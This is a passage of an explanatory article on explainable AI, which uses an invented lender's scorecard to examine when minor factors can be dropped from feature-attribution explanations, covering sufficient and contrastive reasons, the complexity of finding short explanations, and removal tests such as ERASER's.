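# Leaving minor factors out of an explanation: when it is safe and when they must be shown

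## What it means to drop a factor from an explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output, such as why a bank's scoring system refused a loan or why a language model gave one answer and not another. Many of its methods list the things that influenced the output, with a number for the size of each influence. A predictive model may use hundreds of inputs, and a language model has far more internal components, so people who write explanations usually keep the largest influences and drop the rest.

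There are good reasons to drop factors from an explanation. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) cites work in the cognitive and social sciences that says people explain things to each other by picking out a few salient factors. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites the old estimate that a person can handle about seven items at once. But this can leave out many factors. In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), explanations of single decisions gave positive contributions to 20–25 of 92 inputs on one dataset and 59–90 of 478 on another. Someone who sees only the top four cannot tell from those four whether the others were noise or the reason for the outcome.

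### Contributions and what they are relative to

A factor is anything an explanation may cite as having influenced an output: an input such as income, a concept such as politeness, or a component inside a neural network. Its contribution is how much it raises or lowers the model's score relative to some other value of the factor, called the reference value. For example, "debt lowered the score by 2 points" means 2 points relative to a reference level of debt, which could be zero, the average applicant's debt, or a level drawn at random from the data.

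Lundberg and Lee gave the bookkeeping its usual form in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP method:

score = base value + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + … + contribution M

The base value is the score before any factor is counted, and the factors' contributions must add up to the difference between it and the actual score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, write that difference as f(x) − f(x′), where x is the actual input and x′ the reference. Changing x′ may change every contribution. They cite work in which a zero reference and an average reference, for the same model and input, gave contributions that differed in sign for most features. A legitimate reference can still produce a silly explanation. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old loan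 applicant who learns that 15 years of credit history, instead of 3, would have changed the decision.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 0 or more. The score is a base value of 0 plus the contribution of each factor, so removing a factor means subtracting its contribution. One applicant's file contains income, debt, credit history and twenty items about the neighbourhood, such as local arrears rates or the age of the housing.

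| Factor | Contribution | Score without it | Decision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +3.0 | −4.0 | refuse |
| Debt | −2.0 | +1.0 | approve |
| Credit history | +1.0 | −2.0 | refuse |
| One neighbourhood item | −0.15 | −0.85 | refuse |
| All twenty neighbourhood items | −3.0 | +2.0 | approve |

The full score is 3.0 − 2.0 + 1.0 − 3.0 = −1.0, so the lender refuses. The margin is the distance between the score and the point where the decision changes, which here is 1.0. Suppose the refusal letter lists only income, debt and credit history. The twenty neighbourhood items are then the omitted set. The three listed factors add up to +2.0, so the lender would have approved the application based on those alone.

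Few real models are this simple. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) reports that contributions may not add up so neatly in practice, and that standard Shapley values, the kind SHAP computes, can then put factors in the wrong order or give them the wrong sign. The invented lender has none of these problems, so anything wrong with its letter comes from the omission.

### Scores, decisions and general behaviour

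Contributions describe a score, whereas the applicant receives a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, built a small case to show how far apart these can be. Three yes/no inputs A₁, A₂ and A₃ all equal 1. The score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃ = 22

and the system answers yes at 1 or more. They gave each input its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score over every order in which one could add the inputs. A₃ comes out at 10, A₁ and A₂ at 6 each. Yet A₃ cannot alter the decision at all. It has no effect unless A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. So an explanation of the decision could drop the factor with the largest contribution and lose nothing. Size of contribution is a poor guide in both directions, since the lender's smallest items turn out to matter a great deal.

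Explaining one decision also differs from explaining how a model behaves in general, which is often done by averaging. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), for instance, ranks features by their mean absolute contribution across a test set and reports the top ten. Such a ranking can be accurate and still be useless to a particular applicant. If the twenty neighbourhood items count against only one applicant in a hundred, each has an average magnitude of 0.0015 and falls to the bottom of the ranking, even though together they are worth 3 points for that applicant.

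Conversely, a model can use many factors while each of its decisions depends on only a few. Sun and colleagues measured the smallest number of inputs that, when reset to their reference values, would flip a decision. On a German credit dataset, three standard models used up to all 20 inputs, but resetting 1.58 to 1.74 of them on average was enough. On a home-equity credit dataset, the average was about 4. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to write short explanations, but they only measure how few factors can reverse a decision. The lender's case shows that an explanation listing those factors can still omit a large influence.

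### Three ways to shorten the list

Most methods compute every factor's contribution and then shorten the list. Three rules for shortening it are common, and all three usually rank contributions by absolute value.

**Keeping the top k** means fixing a number k in advance and keeping only the k largest contributions. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a language model writes a short narrative from a table of the four largest contributions by absolute value. For the lender's applicant, those would be income, debt, credit history and one neighbourhood item, which sum to +1.85. The language model also receives the prediction, so it would have to write a story about a refusal from a table that favours approval. The paper's metrics check the story against the table, which is assumed to be correct, so a story could pass and still leave the refusal unexplained.

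The plotting tool in the SHAP software library handles this better. It shows at most ten rows by default and, according to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, combines the least influential features into a single term to stay within that limit. The lender's applicant would see nine factors and a tenth row for the fourteen remaining neighbourhood items, with a total of −2.1. That row sits at the bottom of the plot, below six items worth −0.15 each, but a careful reader would notice that its bar is longer than the one for debt. The plot omits the fourteen names but still includes their contributions in the total.

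**Keep what exceeds a threshold.** The writer sets a minimum size instead of a fixed number of factors, so the number kept can vary. *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop* (2023) uses such a rule and notes that the threshold takes some tuning and may need to be lower for datasets with hundreds of features. The lender's letter has three factors with a threshold of 0.5 and twenty-three with 0.1, and no threshold gives a number in between.

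Dividing the data more finely shrinks the contributions. If the lender's engineers had stored the neighbourhood as a single input worth −3.0, it would tie with income for first place under any rule, and the score and the decision would not change. Sarpong and Commey address this in their checklist for published studies by asking authors to state what counts as a feature, how they grouped features, and whether they display signed, absolute or thresholded values.

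**Keep enough to reach a share of the total.** Conti and colleagues write this rule out. Make all contributions non-negative, for example by taking absolute values, and sort them from largest to smallest. Then keep the smallest number k for which

|c₁| + … + |c_k| ≥ τ · (|c₁| + … + |c_M|)

where τ is the chosen share. Tools for tracing the internal workings of language models use the same idea. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of one such package, gives default cut-offs of 0.8 of cumulative influence for the nodes of a graph and 0.98 for its edges.

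Setting a share of the total to keep, rather than a fixed number k of factors, lets the number kept vary with the case. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) kept the top 100 internal features in each layer of a language model. Those 100 accounted for 75–85% of the summed magnitudes in most layers, but about 30% in the first layer, where influence was spread more thinly.

The share rule can select different factors from run to run when many contributions are nearly equal, because methods such as SHAP often rely on random sampling. Conti and colleagues prove that repeated runs will select the same factors if the variation between runs is small compared with the gaps between the kept contributions and the dropped ones. The lender's twenty items have no gaps between their contributions, so at τ = 0.8 chance determines which eight the rule keeps.

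### Why a share of magnitudes is not a share of the outcome

"These factors make up 80% of the total" sounds like a statement about the outcome. It isn't one, if contributions have opposite signs.

The magnitudes in the lender's case add up to 3.0 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 3.0 = 9.0. Income, debt and credit history make up 6.0 of that, or two-thirds, but together they push the score to +2.0, towards approval, so two-thirds is not their share of the refusal. Dividing the signed sums instead gives +2.0 / −1.0, or −200%, which can't be read as a share either.

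A stricter cut-off does not help much. At 80%, the list includes eight neighbourhood items, and the kept contributions sum to 2.0 − 1.2 = +0.8, which is still an approval. The kept sum first falls below zero when the list includes fourteen of the twenty neighbourhood items. By then the list is no longer short, with seventeen of the twenty-three factors and 90% of the total magnitude.

This happens because income at +3.0 and the neighbourhood at −3.0 cancel in the score, but both count in full in the total of magnitudes. That total is therefore 9 when the margin is only 1, so omitted items that make up one-ninth of the total are as large as the whole margin if they all have the same sign. Twenty small items with mixed signs would mostly have offset each other, but these all have the same sign.

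If every contribution has the same sign, a factor's share is the fraction of the distance from the base value to the score that the factor accounts for. A small share doesn't mean the factor is irrelevant to the decision, because even 5% of that distance can determine whether the score crosses the decision threshold.

### True statements and missing influences

Suppose an auditor tests the twenty neighbourhood items by removing them one at a time. Each removal leaves a score of −0.85, which is still a refusal, so the auditor correctly records for each item that removing it did not change the decision. Removing six together leaves a score of −0.10, also a refusal, but removing seven raises the score to +0.05 and reverses the decision.

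Removing debt alone gives a score of +1.0 and reverses the refusal, so "Refused because of debt" is true in a fairly demanding sense. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation of a decision as a set of factors such that changing the whole set changes the decision, but changing only part of it does not. Debt alone meets this definition, as does any of the 77,520 possible groups of seven neighbourhood items. A writer who prefers the shortest explanation will pick debt, and the applicant will not learn that the neighbourhood lowered the score one and a half times as much as debt did.

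The same pattern appears in work on causation in voting. In an 11–0 vote, no single voter could have changed the result, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody brought it about. *Responsibility and blame* gives each voter a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that one vote became critical. By the same count, debt has a responsibility of 1 in the lender's refusal, and each neighbourhood item has 1/7. Each neighbourhood item now gets more than zero, but the measure still scores items one at a time, and a list sorted by it puts debt first and the neighbourhood far from the top.

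An explanation can omit factors that changed the outcome. In the lender's case, the applicant would have got the loan if the neighbourhood items had not been counted. A sufficient reason is a set of factors that settles the decision whatever values the other factors take, so income, debt and credit history are not a sufficient reason for the refusal.

Whether the statements about the kept factors are still true depends on their wording. "Debt lowered your score by 2 points" and "without the debt you would have been approved" are both true. "Debt was the main reason" is false if one counts the neighbourhood as a single influence, because "main" compares debt with factors that the letter leaves out.

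An explanation can fail on one question and not the other. Everything in the lender's letter about debt can be true even if the letter omits the factor that changed the decision. The opposite can happen when an analyst without neighbourhood data estimates the effect of debt from past decisions. If people in the marked-down neighbourhoods also tend to carry more debt, the estimate for debt will include part of the neighbourhood's effect, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. For an applicant with a full score of +5.0, dropping the neighbourhood's −3.0 would not change the decision, but the analyst's figure for debt would still be wrong.

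## Testing whether the kept factors settle the outcome

The philosopher of science Michael Strevens proposes in *Depth* (2011), a summary of his 2008 book of the same name, that an explanation should include only the causes that made a difference to whether the event happened. It can leave out causes that only affected how the event happened.

### Strevens's deletion test

The test starts from a causal model, which is a set of true statements about starting conditions and laws that together imply the event. The derivation must also follow the path by which the causes actually produced the event. If the model still implies the event in this way after one statement is deleted, the factor that statement described made no difference. A statement can also be weakened instead of deleted, for example from "Suzy threw a brick at exactly 17 mph" to "Suzy threw a brick at between 5 and 30 mph". The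 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the example of a breaking window. Countless physical details affect exactly how the glass shatters, but most of them can be left out of an explanation of why it shattered at all.

Strevens's procedure removes factors one after another without putting any back, whereas the auditor in the lender's case put each neighbourhood item back before removing the next. Applied to the lender's twenty items, Strevens's procedure removes an arbitrary six and keeps the other fourteen, because removing a seventh would reverse the refusal.

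Scientists also include statements in their explanations that they know to be false, which philosophers call idealisations. Boyle's law says that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume. The usual explanation of the law treats molecules as infinitely small and so never colliding, although real molecules do collide. Strevens argues that collisions make no difference to whether a gas follows Boyle's law, so the false statement distorts nothing that belongs in the explanation. It can even help, because a physicist who openly assumes that molecules never collide is telling the reader that collisions don't matter here.

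How much distortion is harmless depends on the question. Economists who explain why four neighbouring petrol stations charge the same price assume that drivers can find out prices at no cost. Weatherson, in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*, follows Strevens in taking this to mean that the cost is "close enough to zero for what we are explaining". That is true when explaining the prices, but not when explaining why the stations put up such big signs. Similarly, the lender can treat the neighbourhood's effect as zero when explaining an approval at +5.0, but not when explaining a refusal at −1.0.

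Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes an idealisation that failed. A Dutch health institute simplified its model of nitrogen pollution by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed the assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms.

Backup causes are a problem for the deletion test. Suppose Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock reaches the same spot. If we delete the statement about Billy, the statement about Suzy still implies that the bottle shattered. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* point out that the test then seems to let the explanation omit the real cause.

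Strevens's reply relies on a further requirement, cohesion, which says that all the causal processes that would fit an explanation must be neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. He needs this requirement anyway, to rule out explanations like "Sam ate a carton of raw eggs or drank a bottle of vodka", which implies that Sam will vomit but is a worse explanation than the eggs alone. If Billy's throw and Suzy's throw are not neighbours, the test cannot swap one for the other. But the two rocks might have the same mass and follow nearly the same path, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for a more principled basis for saying that the throws are not neighbours. *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth* (Hall 2012) goes further, arguing that Strevens's definitions do not distinguish a real cause from a backup.

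This is less of a problem for a scoring model. If a bank approves anyone with at least one guarantor, and an applicant has two, neither guarantor secures the approval before the other does. Either one is enough, so the approval has two correct explanations.

Sullivan turned the deletion test into a formula for explanations of models. Let X be all the inputs, I the inputs that an explanation treats as irrelevant, and b the model. The explanation passes for a given decision if

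b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of I

The test has to cover every subset of the omitted factors because large omitted factors can cancel each other out, and removing them all together would miss this. Suppose someone explains the lender's refusal by debt and credit history, and omits income and the whole neighbourhood. The kept contributions are −2.0 + 1.0 = −1.0, which is exactly the full score, so removing all twenty-one omitted factors at once leaves the score unchanged. But removing only the neighbourhood raises the score to +2.0 and reverses the decision.

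Sullivan wrote in 2024 that she knew of no experimental test that captures this rule. Computer scientists who work on explanations with mathematical guarantees study a nearly identical condition, which they call sufficient reasons.

### Sufficient reasons

Let f be a model, x the actual input, and S a set of factors. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the standard definition: S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

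f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z

The notation on the left means an input in which the factors in S keep their actual values from x and all other factors take their values from z. So S settles the decision if no combination of values for the other factors can change it.

Applying this to the lender requires deciding which values are possible. Suppose first that each factor can take only its actual value or its reference value, which contributes 0. If removing a factor means giving it the reference value, the definition then matches Sullivan's rule. The combination most likely to overturn the refusal has income at +3.0 and credit history at +1.0, with every unfixed negative factor at 0. To guarantee a refusal, the fixed factors must therefore add up to less than −4.0. All twenty neighbourhood items only reach −3.0, so debt has to be included. Debt and fourteen items are enough,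 at −4.1, while debt and thirteen items only reach −3.95.

The smallest sufficient reason for the refusal is therefore debt plus any fourteen neighbourhood items, fifteen factors in all. Income is not among them, although it has the joint-largest effect on the score. It pushes towards approval, and those fifteen factors guarantee a refusal even when income contributes its full +3.0.

Wider ranges of values make the list longer. Suppose income can contribute up to +10, credit history up to +2, and each neighbourhood item up to +0.15 for people in better areas. Income and credit history must then be fixed too, because either could otherwise rise and overturn the refusal. The smallest sufficient reason is income, debt, credit history and seventeen neighbourhood items, which is twenty of the twenty-three factors. According to Bassan and colleagues, the definition is commonly criticised because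 a sufficient reason must hold over the entire range of inputs, which can make explanations too large to be informative.

A simple algorithm finds a sufficient reason by deleting one factor at a time:

1. Start with all the factors fixed at their actual values. This set is always sufficient.
2. Pick a factor and free it. If no combination of values for the freed factors can change the decision, leave it free. Otherwise fix it again.
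3. Repeat until every factor has had one turn.

The result is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. One pass is enough because adding factors to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. So if the algorithm could not free a factor while many others were fixed, it could not free that factor later with fewer of them fixed.

However, the result need not be the smallest sufficient reason. Take a second applicant with the same debt and neighbourhood, an income worth +2.5, and a credit history that contributes nothing. The fixed factors must add up to less than −2.5. If the algorithm tries to free debt first, it can, because the twenty neighbourhood items are enough without it, and it ends up with seventeen of those items. If it tries the neighbourhood items first, it ends up with debt and four items. Neither set can be shrunk, but one has seventeen factors and the other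 has five. Trying to free the smallest contributions first works well here, and is roughly what someone writing a short explanation would do anyway.

Each step also requires a search over all the values of the freed factors. This search is easy for an additive score, because the worst case for each factor doesn't depend on the others, but it can be hard for a neural network.

### Contrastive reasons

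A contrastive reason is a set of factors that can reverse the decision if they change while everything else stays as it is. In the same notation, S is a contrastive reason if

f(z_S ; x_rest) ≠ f(x) for at least one possible input z

If each factor can take only its actual or reference value, debt alone is a contrastive reason for the first applicant's refusal, and so is any group of seven neighbourhood items. The Sparse Explanation Value, which Sun and colleagues used for the counts described earlier, is the size of the smallest contrastive reason when factors can only move to their reference values, so it is 1 for this refusal. The smallest sufficient reason for the same refusal has fifteen factors. Anyone reporting that one or two factors usually explain a decision therefore needs to specify whether they mean contrastive or sufficient reasons.

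A set of kept factors is sufficient exactly when the omitted factors do not form a contrastive reason. A sufficient reason must therefore include at least one factor from every contrastive reason. Otherwise, all the factors in some contrastive reason would be free to change, and changing them could reverse the decision.

This gives a quicker way to find the lender's fifteen factors. Debt is a contrastive reason by itself, so the explanation must keep it. Any seven of the twenty neighbourhood items also form a contrastive reason, so the explanation can leave out at most six and must keep the other fourteen, whereas the refusal letter leaves out all twenty.

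It is unsafe to test an explanation by setting all the omitted factors to their reference values and checking whether the kept ones alone produce the same decision. The lender's base value is 0, exactly on the line for approval, so a single neighbourhood item worth −0.15, the age of the housing, produces a refusal when everything else is at its reference value. By that test, the age of the housing would fully explain the refusal. Changing a reference value even slightly could make the same test fail.

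### Allowing some exceptions

One way to get shorter explanations is to allow a few exceptions. S is a δ-sufficient reason if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the other factors are drawn at random:

Pr( f(z) = f(x) given z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

where z comes from a chosen distribution over inputs. Setting δ = 1 gives back the strict definition, at least if every possible input has some chance of turning up. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, works in this spirit. It looks for a short if-then rule under which the model gives the same answer for at least a chosen share of randomly altered inputs. Bassan and colleagues cite that work, among others, as evidence that sufficient and contrastive reasons help people predict a model's behaviour better than lists of contributions do.

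Accepting a small chance of error can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000 and the other 999 have a weight of 1 each. The model answers yes if the total is at least 1,250, and in the example every feature equals 1. A strict sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 of the others. Now suppose only the first is fixed and each of the others is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The others add up to 499.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, and they only need to reach 250. The answer is still yes with a probability above 0.999999, so the first feature alone can replace the set of 251.

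The lender's savings are smaller. Suppose each unfixed factor independently has an even chance of taking its actual value or its reference value.

| Required chance of refusal | Smallest set of fixed factors | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Debt | 1 |
| 90% | Debt and 8 neighbourhood items | 9 |
| 95% | Debt and 10 neighbourhood items | 11 |
| 100% | Debt and 14 neighbourhood items | 15 |

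Holding only debt fixed leaves a 75% chance of refusal. Holding income fixed as well lowers the chance to 50%, and holding all three factors in the refusal letter fixed (income, debt and credit history) lowers it to 5.8%. The letter therefore accounts for the refusal much less well than a shorter explanation that mentions only debt.

This happens because income and credit history count in the applicant's favour. While income is free, it may take its reference value, which makes a refusal more likely. Fixing it at +3.0 rules that out. Subercaseaux and colleagues give a smaller example with five features, where the probability is 1/2 when the first feature is fixed but falls to 3/8 when the first two are fixed, because the second feature's actual value works against the decision. A strict sufficient reason remains sufficient when more factors are fixed, because its guarantee already covers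 all values of the free factors.

It also breaks the deletion algorithm. Suppose a system accepts a form only if its two boxes are both ticked or both blank, and people tick each box independently 10% of the time. Someone ticks both, and the system accepts the form. With both boxes fixed, acceptance is certain. Freeing either one lowers the probability to 10%, so an algorithm that requires 80% keeps both. But freeing both gives 82%, because most people leave both blank, so the algorithm has kept two factors when it needed none.

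### What the distribution assumes

The results in the last few examples depend on the factors being independent. Suppose the 999 small features in the linear model were copies of each other, all 0 or all 1 together. If only the first feature is fixed, the others then add up to 0 half the time, which makes the total 1,000 and changes the answer to no. The probability that fixing the first feature preserves the answer therefore falls from nearly 1 to 1/2.

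In the lender example, correlation can shorten the list. Neighbourhood items are likely to move together because they describe the same place. If all twenty always switch together between their actual and reference values, fixing one fixes them all. Debt and one item are then enough to make the refusal certain, but an applicant who reads "debt and the age of local housing" would not guess that the second item also represents nineteen others.

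Correlation between the omitted and kept factors is a bigger problem. Suppose 96% of people with the applicant's income, debt and credit history live in marked-down neighbourhoods. Fixing those three factors now gives a 96% chance of refusal, so the original letter passes at δ = 0.95. Yet the lender would have approved all of these people if it had ignored the neighbourhood. The three factors predict the refusals because they predict where people live, but the omitted items still cause the refusals. A high probability under a realistic distribution therefore does not show that the omitted factors made no difference.

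Bassan and colleagues distinguish independent distributions from empirical ones, which come from a fixed dataset and can include correlations between features. Precise features cause a problem for empirical distributions. If only one person in the data has an income of exactly £31,482, fixing income leaves only that person's row, and income alone becomes a perfect sufficient reason. Drawing features independently avoids this problem but can produce people who could not exist, as can any method that replaces a removed factor with a reference value.

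### How hard it is to find the shortest explanation

Checking a proposed explanation and finding the shortest one are different problems. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem has no such method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Subercaseaux and colleagues collect the main results for sufficient reasons. The results in the lower row assume yes/no features, with the free ones drawn uniformly at random.

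| Task | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest strict sufficient reason | Polynomial time | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Smallest δ-sufficient reason | No polynomial-time method unless FP = #P | No polynomial-time method unless P = NP | NP^PP-hard |

The labels in the last column mark problems thought to be even harder. For a neural network, we must search for a small set of features and show, for each candidate set, that no values of the other features change the answer. Showing this is itself a hard search. The probabilistic version replaces that inner search with a counting problem. The condition for linear models, FP = #P, would mean that such counting problems also have fast solutions.

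These results are about the smallest explanation in the worst case. For a decision tree, finding a strict sufficient reason that cannot be shrunk takes polynomial time, even though finding the smallest is NP-hard. Freeing factors one at a time no longer works when δ is below 1, so this advantage is lost. Smallest contrastive reasons are easier to find, taking polynomial time for decision trees, though finding them is NP-hard for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues note that similar hardness results hold for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees.

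Accepting a δ-sufficient reason that is only close to the smallest doesn't always make the search easier. For general classifiers with d features, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a δ-sufficient reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, unless P = NP. With a thousand features, the best guarantee such a method could offer is not much better than listing all of them.

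Linear models are the main exception. Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast method for them that returns the smallest explanation for some probability within ε of the target δ, rather than for exactly δ. They argue that a bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants would not mind one that holds for 94.9997%. This relaxation matters because a tiny change in δ can greatly change the size of the smallest explanation.

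The method scores each feature by how strongly its actual value supports the decision, then sorts the features from most supportive to most opposed. With yes/no features drawn uniformly, the shortest explanation is always the first k features on this list for some k. The method picks a random target between δ − ε and δ + ε, then searches for the smallest k whose probability reaches it, estimating each probability by sampling. Because the target is random, the true probability is unlikely to be too close to it for sampling to distinguish the two. The running time grows roughly as d/(ε²γ²), where γ is the allowed chance of failure.

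The sampling takes little computation. Estimating one probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 random inputs under the bound that Subercaseaux and colleagues use. A lender with an additive scorecard therefore can't cite computational difficulty as a reason to skip this test, although it would still have to justify drawing the features independently.

The 2026 results by Bassan and colleagues concern explanations of a model's general behaviour. They call a set of factors a global δ-sufficient reason if the probability in the earlier definition, averaged over all inputs, is at least δ. Averaging removes the problem that made the deletion algorithm fail. Fixing another factor can lower the probability for one applicant, but not the average, because it divides people into smaller groups, and two people from the same smaller group are on average at least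 as likely to get the same decision as two people from the same larger group.

As a result, an algorithm can find, in polynomial time, a global explanation of a decision tree that cannot be shrunk. The same holds for any model, including neural networks and tree ensembles, if the distribution is a fixed dataset. With a fixed dataset, fast methods can also find a global explanation whose size is within a constant multiple of the smallest possible. Bassan and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee any such bound for explanations of single decisions, even under very simple assumptions.

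A refused applicant, however, needs an explanation of a single decision. Suppose again that the twenty neighbourhood items together count against only one applicant in a hundred, independently of income, debt and credit history. Because this is so rare, those three factors are a global sufficient reason with δ = 0.98. But for the applicant refused at −1.0, the same three factors give only a 1% chance of refusal.

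## Removal tests and what replaces a removed factor

Few models are simple enough for us to prove that the factors in a short explanation determine the outcome, so the usual test is to remove some factors, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing explanation methods, including SHAP, are based on removing factors. The methods differ in how they remove a factor, which behaviour of the model they measure (its prediction for one case, say, or its error over a dataset) and how they summarise the results. Anyone testing a finished explanation must also make the first two choices, and either can determine whether the explanation passes.

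### Keeping the named factors, removing them, and removing the rest

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, gave two removal tests the formulas that most later work uses. An explanation in ERASER is a set of words r from the input x. Let m(x) be the probability that the model assigns to the answer it chose. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

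Sufficiency measures how much the model's prediction changes when the input contains only the words the explanation names, so a good explanation scores near zero, although the name suggests it should score high. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when those words are deleted, so a good explanation scores high.

To apply these to the lender, suppose a score of s means a refusal probability of 1/(1 + eˢ). The applicant's score of −1.0 then gives a 73% chance of refusal.

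| Factors named | Refusal probability with only these | Refusal probability without these | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, credit history | 12% | 95% | 0.61 | −0.22 |
| Debt | 88% | 27% | −0.15 | 0.46 |

The original letter fails both tests. Its comprehensiveness is negative because its three factors together favour the applicant, so removing them makes a refusal more likely. A letter that names only debt does well on both tests, even though it leaves out the neighbourhood.

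A tester can also remove all the omitted factors at once and leave the named factors in place. This is the same as the keep-only test if the model and replacement values are the same, because the model receives the same input. The two tests differ if the tester trains a separate model to predict from the named factors. A pass then shows that the named factors can support the answer, but not that the original model would have given that answer without the omitted factors.

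Removing all the omitted factors at once doesn't reveal what the debt-only letter leaves out either, because the effects of income and the neighbourhood cancel out. Testing every subset, as Sullivan's rule requires, would catch the omission. If there are too many subsets to test, a tester can at least remove related factors together, such as the twenty neighbourhood items.

Comprehensiveness is misleading when factors are redundant. For the applicant with two guarantors, an explanation that names one of them has a comprehensiveness of zero, because the other still secures the approval. Its sufficiency is also zero, which is a perfect score. Sufficiency doesn't penalise unnecessary factors, so an explanation that names every factor always gets a perfect zero. Both formulas measure changes in probability, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 counts the same as one from 0.55 to 0.45, even though the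 second would flip a yes/no decision.

The raw scores mean little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each text by importance, took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the scores. On film reviews, words chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Randomly ranked words scored 0.058 and 0.330, so LIME did better than random ranking on both measures. On a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, meaning the model was more confident with part of the passage than with all of it. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they did not claim that their formulas were the best.

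### Why testing factors one at a time is not enough

Removing twenty omitted factors one at a time tests only twenty of the 1,048,575 possible groups. In an additive model this needn't matter, because the separate changes in score add up to the effect of removing all the factors together. The auditor who removed each neighbourhood item separately should have recorded the scores as well as the twenty unchanged decisions. Each removal raised the score by 0.15, so removing all twenty would raise it by 3.0.

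When factors interact, even the scores are not enough. Removing either guarantor alone changes nothing, so the individual effects add up to zero, but removing both turns the approval into a refusal. A tester who doesn't know that the model is additive has to remove the factors together.

### Choosing the replacement

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a removed factor usually gets a reference value. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter account of the same framework, defines a function F that makes predictions from any subset of the features. F is an extension of the model f if it agrees with f when all the features are present. This definition doesn't specify what F does when a feature is absent, and the 26 methods handle absence in different ways, including zeros, blurred pixels and samples from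 the data.

In this example, the choice of what replaces a removed factor decides whether the explanation passes. A lender refuses anyone whose monthly income is less than twice their rent. It refuses an applicant with an income of £2,500 and a rent of £1,500, and the explanation gives only the income. Among all applicants, 80% pay £1,500 in rent and 20% pay £500, for an average of £1,300. Among applicants with an income of £2,500, 98% pay £1,500. Suppose an explanation passes if income alone preserves the refusal at least 90% of the time.

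| What replaces the rent | Calculation | Result | May the explanation omit rent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | f(2,500; 0) | Approve | No |
| The average | f(2,500; 1,300) | Refuse | Yes |
| A rent drawn from all applicants | average of f(2,500; Z) | 80% refuse | No |
| A rent drawn from applicants on £2,500 | average of f(2,500; Z), given income | 98% refuse | Yes |

Every row uses the same model, applicant and explanation. Some people pay no rent, such as those who live with their parents, but zero is the most favourable rent for the applicant. Nobody pays the average rent, and it is just above the £1,250 that this applicant could afford under the rule. The last two rows show the calculation behind the probabilistic sufficient reasons described earlier, first with independent features and then with correlated ones.

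Researchers disagree about the last two. Covert and colleagues argue for sampling from the distribution conditional on the kept features, because it is the only method of removal consistent with the axioms of probability. But in the example, the explanation without rent passes under this method because income predicts rent, even though the lender's rule uses rent directly. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, summarise the choice as being "true to the data" or "true to the model". An applicant who wants to know whether a cheaper flat would have helped needs an explanation that is true to the model, so a pass under conditional sampling alone should not be a reason to leave rent out of their explanation.

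The choice does not always matter this much. Padi and colleagues studied models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly from thirteen features, such as the problem's difficulty and the student's earlier accuracy. They computed SHAP values with two treatments of absent features. One follows the training data's path through the model's decision trees, and the other draws replacements from a background sample. The two feature rankings correlated at 0.989 on one dataset and 0.996 on another, although the sizes of some contributions changed noticeably. So a list of the top five features would have been much the same under either treatment, but a list of features whose contributions exceeded a cut-off might have differed.

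Replacing removed features with a single fixed value can also cause trouble. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, identify this as a common weakness of methods that select features for each case, several of which fill the gaps with zeros. They instead fill the gaps many times with samples that fit the kept features, run the model on each completed input and average the predictions. On datasets where they knew which features mattered, this led to more reasonable selections. Researchers who remove components inside a language model must also choose what to put in their place.

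### Removing with and without retraining

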